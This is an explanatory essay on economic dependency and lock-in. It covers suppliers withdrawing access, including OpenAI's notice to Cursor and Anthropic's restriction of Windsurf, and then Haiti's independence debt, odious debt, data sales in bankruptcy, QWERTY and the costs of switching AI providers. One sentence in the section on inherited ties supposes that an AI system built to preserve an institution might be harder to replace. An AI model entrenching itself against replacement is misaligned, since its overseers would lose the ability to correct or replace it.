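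Ratings are particularly hard to move, because other people have to trust them. In *The duality of reputation portability*, an online experiment with 239 participants, workers with more imported ratings attracted more demand, but imported ratings had less effect than ratings earned on the site itself. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023), an online experiment with 180 clients of five gig-work platforms, suggests that imported ratings can affect trust only when they are for the same type of job and the worker has no ratings on the new platform.

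The platforms also need to be similar, according to the Berlin School of Economics' description of an experiment by Timm Teubner and his co-authors. A driver's five-star rating may be a poor guide to how well the same person would look after a rented flat. *In Stars We Trust* (Hesse, Teubner and Adam, 2022) finds that an imported score can also do harm, depending on its value. *Takeaway Trust*, which uses consumer surveys and data from a real marketplace, finds that buyers are generally open to imported seller ratings but that nobody has yet found an adequate way to display them.

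These results are still moderately encouraging for the potter. Imported ratings seem to work best when a seller has just joined a similar site and has no ratings there, which is when she needs them most. But they probably wouldn't be worth as much as the ratings she left behind. If her records and ratings were worth only 10 on another site, instead of 30, she would get that 10 plus half of the remaining 40, or 30 in total. The better packaging and delivery would also cost 30, so she would still have no reason to invest in them.

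## Access that can be withdrawn

The marketplace that holds the potter's ratings can also close her account. A customer who rents a machine at least has it on the premises, but a service run by its supplier stops working when the supplier stops running it.

A supplier can close a customer's account or cancel its *key*, the secret code that identifies the customer's software. It can also change the terms of its *application programming interface* (API), the channel through which other companies' programs use the service, or limit how many requests a customer may send. Some physical equipment can also be shut off remotely. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops could not use farm machines they had stolen from a Ukrainian dealer because the machines had been locked remotely.

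### When a threat is credible

Suppose a design firm makes 100 a day using an online service, the supplier earns 5 a day from the firm, and replacing the service would take 20 days. If the supplier could cut the firm off without warning, the firm would lose 2,000 while it moved, so it would accept any single demand that cost it less than that. With 20 days' notice, the firm could move while the old service still worked, and the threat would be much weaker. The length of the notice period can therefore matter more than the price.

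A threat to withdraw access is credible when withdrawal would do the holder little harm and the customer a lot, and the customer can't quickly find a substitute. As with the printing press, the threat can work even if cutting off access would break the contract.

The supplier in the example risks losing more than 5 a day, because other customers may see the shut-off and leave. If it has 1,000 similar customers and 20 of them leave as a result, it loses 36,500 a year, about eighteen times the most it could have extracted from the design firm. Other customers may stay but protect themselves. If a standby supplier costs 300 a year and cuts switching time from 20 days to 2, it reduces the loss from a shut-off by 1,800, so it is worth paying for if the chance of a shut-off is more than one in six each year. Few customers would think the risk was that high until they saw a shut-off happen to someone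 else.

A provider that cuts off a customer's access also loses its leverage, because a customer that has moved to another provider no longer depends on that access. A tighter usage limit hurts the customer but leaves it with access it could still lose, and other customers are less likely to hear about the change.

### When a government gives the order

A supplier that cares about revenue has reason to be careful about cutting off customers, but a state may make that decision for it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states can use companies against their opponents. Because of network effects, international networks for money and information tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an opponent, which the paper calls the *chokepoint effect*. It can also watch what passes through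 the hub, which the paper calls the *panopticon effect*.

One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages about international payments between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited it from serving them. Farrell and Newman stress that a state can use a hub on its territory this way only if it also has laws and agencies that let it direct the company running the hub. A government may also have to choose between monitoring a bank's traffic and cutting the bank off, because disconnection ends the traffic it could monitor.

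A threat to shut off access is more credible when a government can order it. The company might lose thousands of worried customers, but the officials who give the order don't bear that loss, and the company may face penalties if it refuses.

The International Criminal Court is a disputed example. In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing him services. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

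Both versions can be true, since one official can lose an account while the organisation keeps its contract. They don't show whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court did so to protect everyone else's service. If the court disconnected him, the risk of a wider shut-off was enough to make it comply. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

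### OpenAI and Cursor

Software developers use Cursor to write code with AI models from several companies. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. The purchase closed on 14 August, so Anysphere, an OpenAI customer, became part of an OpenAI competitor.

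Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shut-off date of 12 November, 76 days away, and called this the maximum notice under the contract. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but would not get any new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

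OpenAI could do this because of a *change-of-control* clause, which lets one party end a contract if the other gets a new owner. Such clauses protect suppliers from having to serve an owner they would not have chosen. They also give a supplier some influence over who buys its customers, because a company may be worth less to a buyer if the sale could end its access to an important input. OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after the sale, so it had a reason to give notice even if it hoped to negotiate.

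OpenAI said it was pulling its models from Cursor because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated its terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, the admission concerned *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. In the earlier dispute, OpenAI had depended on Twitter for data, paying about $2 million a year for access to its full stream of posts until Musk decided the price was too low and ended the arrangement, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The research firm IDC pointed out in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody had accused Cursor itself of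 misusing OpenAI's models.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The company had reason to reassure its customers, and the figure doesn't measure how much Cursor would have lost by going without Astra. But if the figure is accurate, most users could probably have carried on much as before.

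Cursor users who wanted OpenAI's models could still have used them. On its help page, OpenAI told them to enter their own API key in Cursor and pay OpenAI directly, or to install an extension for Codex, OpenAI's own coding assistant. International Business Times also mentions access through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that a user's own key would not have worked with Cursor's autocomplete, its background agents or several other features.

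Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's, took the opposite approach. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own models, including Composer 2, which it built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its learned parameters, so a company that has downloaded the model can keep running it whatever the developer does later. But Cursor told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, so political pressure could still deprive it of this alternative.

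OpenAI did not carry out the shut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got what it calls stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

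OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays some guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer, but nothing confirms them.

OpenAI's threat was fairly weak for the models Cursor already had, because they carried little of Cursor's traffic and users had substitutes. It was probably stronger for Astra, which Cursor couldn't get from anyone else on the same terms. OpenAI obtained new protections, so the notice may have given it some leverage, but the terms of the agreement aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which company conceded more.

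### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic had treated another coding tool, Windsurf, very differently. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic restricted its access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude in July after another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy it.

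Windsurf, like Cursor, had its access restricted because of its buyer rather than anything it had done, and Anthropic acted before a sale had taken place. The shorter notice also made the restriction more disruptive, since Windsurf had to find other capacity within a week, while Cursor had 76 days to arrange replacements.

IDC thinks Anthropic may have treated Cursor better because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. Clubic, again citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. IDC's explanation would fit Emerson's account, in which one side's power over another lies in the other's dependence on it. Anthropic could threaten Windsurf with little risk to itself, but a dispute with SpaceX might have endangered its own supply of computing power. This is only a plausible reading, because Anthropic may simply have seen a chance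 to gain the customers that OpenAI was giving up.

### Making access worse without cutting it off

An AI company that competes with its own customers can also keep supplying them but give them worse service. It can answer their requests more slowly, limit how much text the model can consider at once, or withhold features that its own product has. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when this kind of foreclosure is profitable.

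Suppose an AI provider sells model access to a rival coding tool with 100 customers and earns a profit of 10 per customer. Its own coding tool earns a profit of 40 per customer. If the provider slows the rival's service and 10 customers switch to its own tool, it gains 400 and loses 100 in profit from access, a net gain of 300. But the rival may respond by sending some of its remaining traffic to another provider. The rival's remaining 90 customers bring the provider 900 in profit, so the slowdown loses the provider money if the rival moves more than a third of their traffic.

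Besanson's model has one provider and many similar rivals. The provider gives its own application better service than theirs when

α · m · s₀ · (1 − s₀ + s) > p · ρ · η / q

The left side measures what the provider gains by improving its own application's service and worsening its rivals'. α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The right side is the access revenue the provider would lose. p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, and η measures how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, q.

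A provider therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own application is very profitable, and less when it earns a lot from selling access or when rivals can leave easily. Besanson's η covers rivals that close down, change provider or move only part of their traffic. Multi-homing and software that routes requests between models both raise η. Multi-homing can also help a rival notice discrimination, because the rival can compare suppliers side by side.

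Using several providers (multi-homing) fails when an application depends heavily on the features of one model. It might also fail if every good provider treats rival applications badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own coding tools, but Besanson leaves competition between providers to future work.

The danger can also grow over time. In a two-period version that Besanson calls "open early, closed late", the provider treats everyone equally until other companies have built their products around its model. It then lowers the quality of their service until they would be just as well off leaving. For the customer who gets a surplus of 40 by staying and 15 by leaving, the provider could lower quality until staying was also worth only 15. Application makers that expect this may never build on the model, even when it would be efficient to do so.

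A provider can also reserve its best model for selected customers. Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to about twelve partners in April 2026 while selling a less capable model to everyone. Switching between generally available models does not help a customer that needs the reserved one. OpenAI's August notice would have put Cursor in this position with Astra. Besanson argues that the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds the model, but this holds only if no other developer sells an equally good one.

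Besanson calls the paper's figures for individual companies illustrative, and they deserve little weight. The gap in service quality should equal the left side of the formula minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that the paper sets to 1. The paper reports a gap of about 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's own values for Google, including 20 rivals, the formula can't give more than about 0.08 whatever the market shares. The model is more useful for identifying what evidence to look for. In April 2026, Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool, and suggests comparing the tool's speed and features with those of rival tools that use the same models.

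### Why suppliers want to be able to withdraw access

Suppliers have good reasons to keep the power to withdraw access. If a customer uses a model's outputs to train a competing one, the supplier can't take back what the new model has learned. A lawsuit may come too late, but cancelling the customer's key stops further copying at once. IDC argues that Cursor could have given SpaceX an unusually valuable stream of outputs from complex programming work.

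Security can matter even more. A company that discovers a customer using its model to break into computers should be able to cut that customer off immediately, without the 76 days that Cursor got. OpenAI wrote that more capable models such as Astra made it more responsible for how customers used them, and Engadget reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development over cybersecurity concerns. Besanson accepts that limiting a dangerous model to a few partners can benefit society even when it also benefits the provider. A supplier that could never withdraw access would probably give it to fewer people.

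Withdrawing access can both protect a supplier's terms and weaken its competitor. IDC points out that asking Cursor's users to bring their own API keys would have made misuse easier to trace. It would also have brought their payments directly to OpenAI, and IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex. The December agreement is consistent with OpenAI mainly wanting protection against distillation, but a company seeking better commercial terms might have done the same.

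A supplier's reasons are easier to judge if it publishes its rules in advance and applies them equally to competitors and other customers. Besanson proposes such requirements, including equal service quality and openness about who may use a restricted model. A change-of-control clause gives customers some warning, because they agree to it beforehand, but the supplier can usually invoke it without showing that the new owner has done anything wrong.

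## How dependency outlives its creator

A company's contracts normally survive when someone buys the company, which is why change-of-control clauses exist. Dependency can also survive the death of a founder or the fall of a government. Sometimes a successor inherits the power to set terms and can make demands because leaving is hard. In other cases leaving is also hard, but nobody is in a position to demand anything, as with a keyboard layout that most typists have learned and no company owns.

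### How a successor inherits control

The simplest way to hand over control is *assignment*, the legal transfer of a contract, debt or right to a new holder. A lender can usually sell a loan without the borrower's permission. The new holder gets only the rights the old one had, but may use them differently. Suppose a local bank can demand repayment of a loan at any time, but never does because it wants the borrower's future business. If it sells the loan to a debt collector that doesn't lend, the terms stay the same, but the collector is much more likely to demand repayment because it has no future business to lose.

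Buying a company's shares doesn't require assigning its contracts, since the company keeps them under its new owner. In a merger, the surviving company usually takes over the other's contracts automatically.

A trust can preserve its founder's wishes for even longer. The founder gives property to trustees, who must manage it on the founder's terms, and new trustees replace those who die or retire. A charitable trust can continue forever. A school that depends on a trust's income can't bargain with a dead founder, so if the terms become unworkable, someone has to ask a court or regulator to change them.

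Promises about land can bind people who never made them. In 1808 the owner of the garden in London's Leicester Square sold it to a buyer who promised not to build on it. A later owner, Moxhay, knew about the promise but had not made it himself, and in *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) an English court stopped him from building. Someone who buys land with such a covenant can pay less for it, much as locked-in customers may get an early discount, but people born in a country with a large debt get no similar compensation.

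### Haiti's independence debt

Haiti won independence from France in 1804, after a revolution that also freed its enslaved people, but no other country would recognise it. In April 1825 King Charles X of France decreed that he would grant Haiti independence if it paid 150 million francs in five instalments and gave French trade favourable treatment. The money would compensate former plantation owners, whose claimed losses included the people they had enslaved. *A Debt of Dishonor* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports that fourteen French warships with 528 cannons arrived in July and that Haiti accepted within days. Haitian leaders had offered an indemnity in earlier negotiations, but the fleet made this demand hard to refuse.

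The indemnity could have equalled anything from ten to 58 years of Haiti's revenue, because estimates of that revenue vary widely. The French national library's *Haiti's independence debt* puts the indemnity at no less than ten years of Haiti's revenue, but 15% of one year's revenue for the French state. The New York Times' *Haiti's Lost Billions* cites a 19th-century Haitian historian who thought the first instalment alone was about six times Haiti's revenue that year, which implies about 30 years for the whole sum.

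Haiti had to borrow to make the first payment. In November 1825 a group of French banks agreed to pay 80 francs for every 100 Haiti promised to repay, so Haiti received 24 million francs and owed 30 million, with 6% interest on the full amount. The interest came to 1.8 million francs a year. That would have taken about 70% of Haiti's annual revenue on the lowest estimate, about 2.6 million, before Haiti repaid any of the loan or paid any more of the indemnity.

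Haiti defaulted on the second instalment, and it needed help from the French Treasury to keep up with the loan in 1826 and 1827. Charles X lost his throne in 1830, but the new king's government kept the claim. In 1838 it cut the remaining indemnity from 120 million francs to 60 million and formally recognised Haiti as a sovereign state. Haiti's president, Jean-Pierre Boyer, went into exile after a revolution in 1843, and his successors inherited the debt. They suspended payments, resumed them in 1849, and stopped again from 1867 to 1869, until another new government resumed them. As Oosterlinck and colleagues put it, the law treats states and their obligations as having infinite life.

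American banks later gained much of the power over Haiti's finances. From 1910, National City Bank of New York bought up Haiti's national bank, as well as railway debt that the government had guaranteed. Debt payments grew to more than 80% of government revenue. Concern about the banks' loans helped cause the American occupation of 1915 to 1934, which made repaying foreign creditors a main goal of policy. In 1922 and 1923 the government sold $23.7 million of bonds in the United States, largely to repay French lenders and National City Bank. The creditors had changed, but debt payments still took more than 30% of revenue from 1925 to 1936. Much of this later debt came from new borrowing, so not every payment was part of what Charles X demanded.

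Force explains why Haiti agreed to the debt in 1825 better than it explains why Haiti agreed to new terms in 1838. Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that by 1838 Haiti could in theory have repudiated the debt. Instead, it accepted a smaller debt in exchange for fuller recognition.

Their estimates of the cost depend heavily on what Haiti could have earned on the money. If it had invested 90 million francs at 1% above inflation, the fund would now be worth $2.9 billion, or $125 billion at 3%. These figures may be too high, because few governments would leave such a fund untouched for two centuries, or too low, because the debt could have contributed to bad government and slow growth.

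Successive French governments could collect the debt because the state continued, and the same continuity lets Haiti's current government ask for the money back. In 2004 a French official said the case had been closed since 1885. But on 3 December 2026 the National Assembly voted unanimously at first reading for a bill to set up a committee to study restitution, according to Boursorama's *Assemblée : quatre succès pour les écologistes*. The Senate must still consider the bill, which creates no right to compensation, according to ABC Color's *Diputado de Martinica celebra resolución de propuesta de daños por esclavitud* (2026). Diario Libre's *Haití aplaude resolución de Asamblea francesa sobre daños derivados de trata* (2026) reports that Haiti's prime minister welcomed the vote but said it could not replace concrete steps to calculate and return the sum.

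### Odious debt

A new government normally inherits its predecessor's debts even if the predecessor was a dictator who stole the money. Under the legal doctrine of *odious debt*, a successor should not have to repay money that a regime borrowed without the people's consent and did not use for their benefit. Successors often pay anyway, because creditors may seize the country's assets abroad or refuse to lend to it again.

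*Odious Debt* (Kremer and Jayachandran 2003) proposes judging the borrower before the loan instead of after it. An international institution would declare a government odious, and other countries would change their laws so that creditors could not seize assets over any loan made after the declaration. A bank that expected the next government to refuse payment would then have little reason to lend. The paper also points out that trade sanctions tempt smugglers with large profits, whereas a lender who breaks loan sanctions risks its own money.

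One objection is that the institution might favour debtors and call ordinary debts odious, which would make borrowing more expensive for legitimate governments. Suppose lenders would charge a reliable government 5% interest. If they thought there was a 10% chance that a tribunal would later cancel the debt, they would have to charge almost 17% to earn the same on average. If they feared cancellation enough, they might not lend at all.

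Kremer and Jayachandran (2002), in *Odious Debt*, reply that the institution should have power only over future loans. It could not free a favoured debtor from existing debt, so it would have more reason to judge honestly. Loans made before the declaration would stay enforceable, and the reliable government could still borrow at about 5%. This seems a good answer, although lenders might still worry that a government under sanctions would default on its older loans because it could not refinance them.

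The proposal does not help countries that already owe odious debts. It also needs the cooperation of the governments whose courts enforce the loans. In Haiti's case, that would have meant asking France to stop French banks from lending Haiti the money to pay France.

### Customers' data after a bankruptcy

When a company fails, its customers' data may be among the most valuable things it has left to sell. The genetic testing company 23andMe held data on about 15 million people when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It said any buyer would have to comply with its privacy policy. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid, but TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, later outbid it with $305 million. TTAM promised to let customers delete their accounts and genetic data and withdraw from research.

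Customers could therefore refuse to let TTAM keep their data, but they could not veto the sale. Several states had argued that the company needed each customer's consent first. Deleting an account also could not remove a customer's information from completed research, or the DNA they shared with relatives who stayed in the database.

Users of Character.AI, who chat with AI characters, had weaker assurances when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its privacy policy let it disclose information in a sale of the company, but a notice on its website said that it did not sell personal information for money, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to help ensure that any sale of sensitive conversations followed the policy, users' choices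 and the law.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret until the judge made it name Octave Advisors, an investment firm. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour users' deletion requests. If they were right, the buyer could have acquired the data without being bound by the promises that had persuaded people to share it. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale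 until it knew whether Character.AI had been entitled to collect the data at all.

Character.AI then announced a deal with Smirks and Pangs for just over $32 million. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that users' data would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, except for users under 18, whose accounts and data would not transfer. The deal still needed court approval.

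Adults who don't want the new owner to have their conversations can delete their accounts or export their data first, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* (2026) warns that an exported conversation may not work in another chatbot. Abraham's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that the company planned to wind down the platform if no buyer was willing to run it, in which case users would have lost their characters. Someone with two years of conversations might accept a lot from a new owner to avoid losing their characters.

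### Dependency without a controller

A dependency that nobody controls can start with small accidents. The economist Brian Arthur studied how this happens when a technology has *increasing returns*, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

A simple version of his argument uses an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin.

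After 98 draws the urn has 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. Neither colour had an advantage at the start, so a large majority of red is no evidence that red is better. The first few draws matter most. The first red ball added raises red's share from 50% to 67%, while adding one to an urn with 50 of each raises it only to 50.5%. One blue ball would cancel that first red one, but an urn with 90 red and 10 blue needs 80 more blue balls to restore the balance. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that early, possibly accidental, events influence a later outcome that is hard to reverse.

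Both colours normally survive in this urn. One technology takes over only if the leader's share of newcomers is larger than its share of current users. If each newcomer asks three users, picked at random, and copies the majority, a technology with 60% of users attracts about 65% of newcomers, and one with 90% attracts about 97%. The leader's share therefore tends towards 100%.

In Arthur's 1989 article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, people also have their own preferences. Suppose that if nobody else used either technology, half of them would value A at 4 more than B and the other half would prefer B. Suppose also that each additional user makes a technology worth 1 more to everyone. If several people who prefer B happen to arrive early and put it more than 4 users ahead, every newcomer from then on will choose B, even those who prefer A.

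### Was QWERTY a mistake?

Paul David's history of the QWERTY keyboard follows this pattern. The layout helped stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Once people learned to type without looking, employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because employers had the machines. By the time better machines made jams less of a problem, QWERTY was the standard. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

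Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's experiments were badly designed, and that August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was probably involved in them. In a 1956 study for the federal government, typists who had retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists given extra training on their own layout. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large typing office could have profited from it without waiting for anyone else to switch. This is a strong reason to doubt that Dvorak's advantage was anywhere near as large as the Navy's results suggested.

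Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. In the first, early conditions affect the outcome, but it is still the best available. In the second, people make a sensible choice with the information they have and regret it later. In the third, which is the only kind they consider a market failure, a better path was feasible at the time. Even if the Dvorak keyboard layout is slightly better than QWERTY, choosing QWERTY might have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

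Whether or not QWERTY is slower than Dvorak, it gives nobody control over typists, because nobody can charge them for using it or threaten to take it away. But someone can later gain control of a system that people already depend on, as happened with the SWIFT network that banks relied on.

Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, doubts that markets often get stuck with inferior technology. He argues that small groups of users can agree to switch together, and that firms can coordinate larger groups. He also thinks the problem could arise only in communications, computing and some electronics, where firms have good reasons to make their products work together. As an example, he notes that the European Commission expected Microsoft's media player to dominate its market, but competition from Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes proved that prediction wrong.

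Spulber is probably right that severe technological lock-in is rare, since new products replace old ones all the time. His argument is weaker where large groups can't coordinate or where a leading firm profits from incompatibility, as Gillette did with its razors. It also leaves some risk of lock-in for computing, which includes AI.

### What ends inherited ties

A successor's power can expire if the law sets a deadline for using it. *Limitation periods* stop creditors from suing after a set number of years, usually six for an ordinary contract debt in England. A part payment can restart the period, so a creditor that keeps collecting small sums may still be able to enforce an old debt.

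*Rules against perpetuities* limit how long people can control property after they die. Under the traditional rule, a future owner's right to the property must become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made. If that person was a newborn who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years. England now sets a period of 125 years for most new private trusts. Some American states, including South Dakota, have abolished the rule, so a family there can set up a trust that never ends.

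Bankruptcy can free a person from most debts, although tenants in the cotton South could soon have fallen back into debt if they still needed the same lender. An American bankruptcy court can often sell a failed company's assets free of claims against the company, which helps a successor. Countries have no bankruptcy court, so a government that can't pay must renegotiate its debt, as Haiti did in 1838, or repudiate it. The Soviet government, which had much less to fear from foreign warships than Haiti did, repudiated the Tsar's bonds. When it sought recognition in the 1920s, it used promises to repay them as a bargaining tool, according to Oosterlinck and colleagues.

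Some dependencies end without any legal change because the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, as with the printing press in the hold-up example. But the QWERTY layout outlasted the typewriter because people could use the same typing skills on a computer.

Inherited ties therefore seem to last mainly when someone enforces them or when the people bound by them still benefit. Nobody has to enforce QWERTY, because each new typist gains by learning the layout already on most keyboards. Haiti's debt to France was backed by French warships in 1825 and by the benefit of fuller recognition in 1838. Enforcers lose power or change their minds, although an AI system built to preserve an institution might be harder to replace.

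American racial covenants show what can happen when enforcement stops. Many property deeds barred Black people from buying or living in a house, and these restrictions also bound later owners. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that state courts could not enforce them. The wording remained in many deeds, but neighbours could no longer get a court to remove a Black family from a house it had bought. A covenant could still discourage a buyer who didn't know about the ruling or feared the neighbours, just as void non-competes still keep some workers in their jobs.

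## How hard it is to change AI provider

A company that changes AI provider can keep some of what it has built but has to redo the rest. How much it has to redo depends on what it uses the AI for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, for example, can switch in a minute.

A hypothetical travel insurer uses an AI model to handle claims. The model reads each claim, looks up the policy, requests missing receipts and drafts a decision for an employee to approve.

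### What the insurer has to rebuild

The easiest part to change is the *model call*, the request that the insurer's software sends to the model. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may only have to change the web address, the access key and the model's name.

With an open-weight model, the insurer can even change supplier without changing model, so it keeps its prompts and tests. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) counted 16 companies that would run the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for customers, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

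If the model changes, the insurer has to revisit its *prompts*, the written instructions that accompany each request. Its staff may have spent months adjusting the wording until the old model stopped approving claims without receipts, and that wording may work less well on the new one. Rewriting the prompts could take a few days, but checking the result takes longer. If the old model handles 98% of claims correctly and the new one 97%, the insurer would need about 3,800 test claims for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it has already graded the old model's answers, grading the new ones at two minutes each would take about 127 hours.

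The insurer also uses *embeddings* to find the right page of a policy. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the meaning of a passage. The software makes one for each page and one for each question, then picks the pages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

Embeddings from two models can't be mixed, because each model arranges meanings in its own way. Imagine lists of only two numbers. The old model places lost luggage at (1, 0) and medical bills at (0, 1), and the new one happens to do the reverse. Either model works well alone. But if the new model embeds a question about lost luggage and the software compares it with pages the old model embedded, it will return the page on medical bills. The software won't report an error, so the insurer may not notice until customers complain. (If the lists differ in length, the comparison fails outright.)

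The insurer therefore has to embed every page again, which is usually cheap. AI companies measure usage in *tokens*, which are word fragments. Ten million passages of 500 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which would cost $500 at 10 cents per million. Checking that searches still find the right pages would cost more. The insurer could instead keep the old embedding model and replace only the model that writes the decisions.

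*Fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, makes switching providers harder. If the insurer fine-tuned a closed model, the supplier normally keeps the resulting parameters. The insurer can take its examples elsewhere, if it kept them, and pay to train another model. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model it had downloaded, it can take the whole model.

Small differences between models matter more in an *agent*, a system in which the model carries out many steps without waiting for a person. If a task has 20 steps and any failure ruins it, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 82% of tasks correctly. At 98% per step, it completes only 67%. Switching to a model that scores almost as well on single answers may therefore require redesigning the workflow.

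The agent also needs *connectors* to the insurer's email, payment system and customer records. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, makes these connections easier to reuse, but the insurer must still decide what the new supplier's software may read and change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the credentials and access policies for these connections as switching costs, along with conversation history and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. An insurer might finish the programming in a week, then wait three months for its security department to approve the new supplier.

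Employees also have to change their habits. A claims handler who knows that the old model misreads handwritten receipts will check those carefully, but won't yet know what mistakes the new model makes. A manager who believes the company could change providers in a week may be thinking only of the code that calls the model.

### When the supplier retires a model

Staying with the same supplier doesn't avoid all this work, because AI companies regularly retire old models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down several older embedding models the following January. Customers had to embed their documents again, and OpenAI offered to pay for the processing. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is plenty of time to change a model name, but it could be tight for the insurer's security department if the replacement needs new approval.

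When a supplier retires a model, its customers have to do some of the work of switching anyway, which weakens the supplier's hold on them. Suppose moving to the supplier's newer model would cost the insurer 30 and moving to a rival's would cost 50. While the old model remains available, the insurer can stay at no cost, so leaving costs 50 more than staying. Once the old model is retired, leaving costs only 20 more. A supplier that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to make its new models behave like its old ones.

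Customers change models quickly, but they change developers less often. The web-hosting company Vercel runs an AI Gateway that passes customers' requests to many different models. In July 2026, 81% of the gateway's tokens went to models that had not been on it six months earlier, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a similar but larger service, on average 35% of the ten models customers spent the most on were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 80% of the top ten developers.

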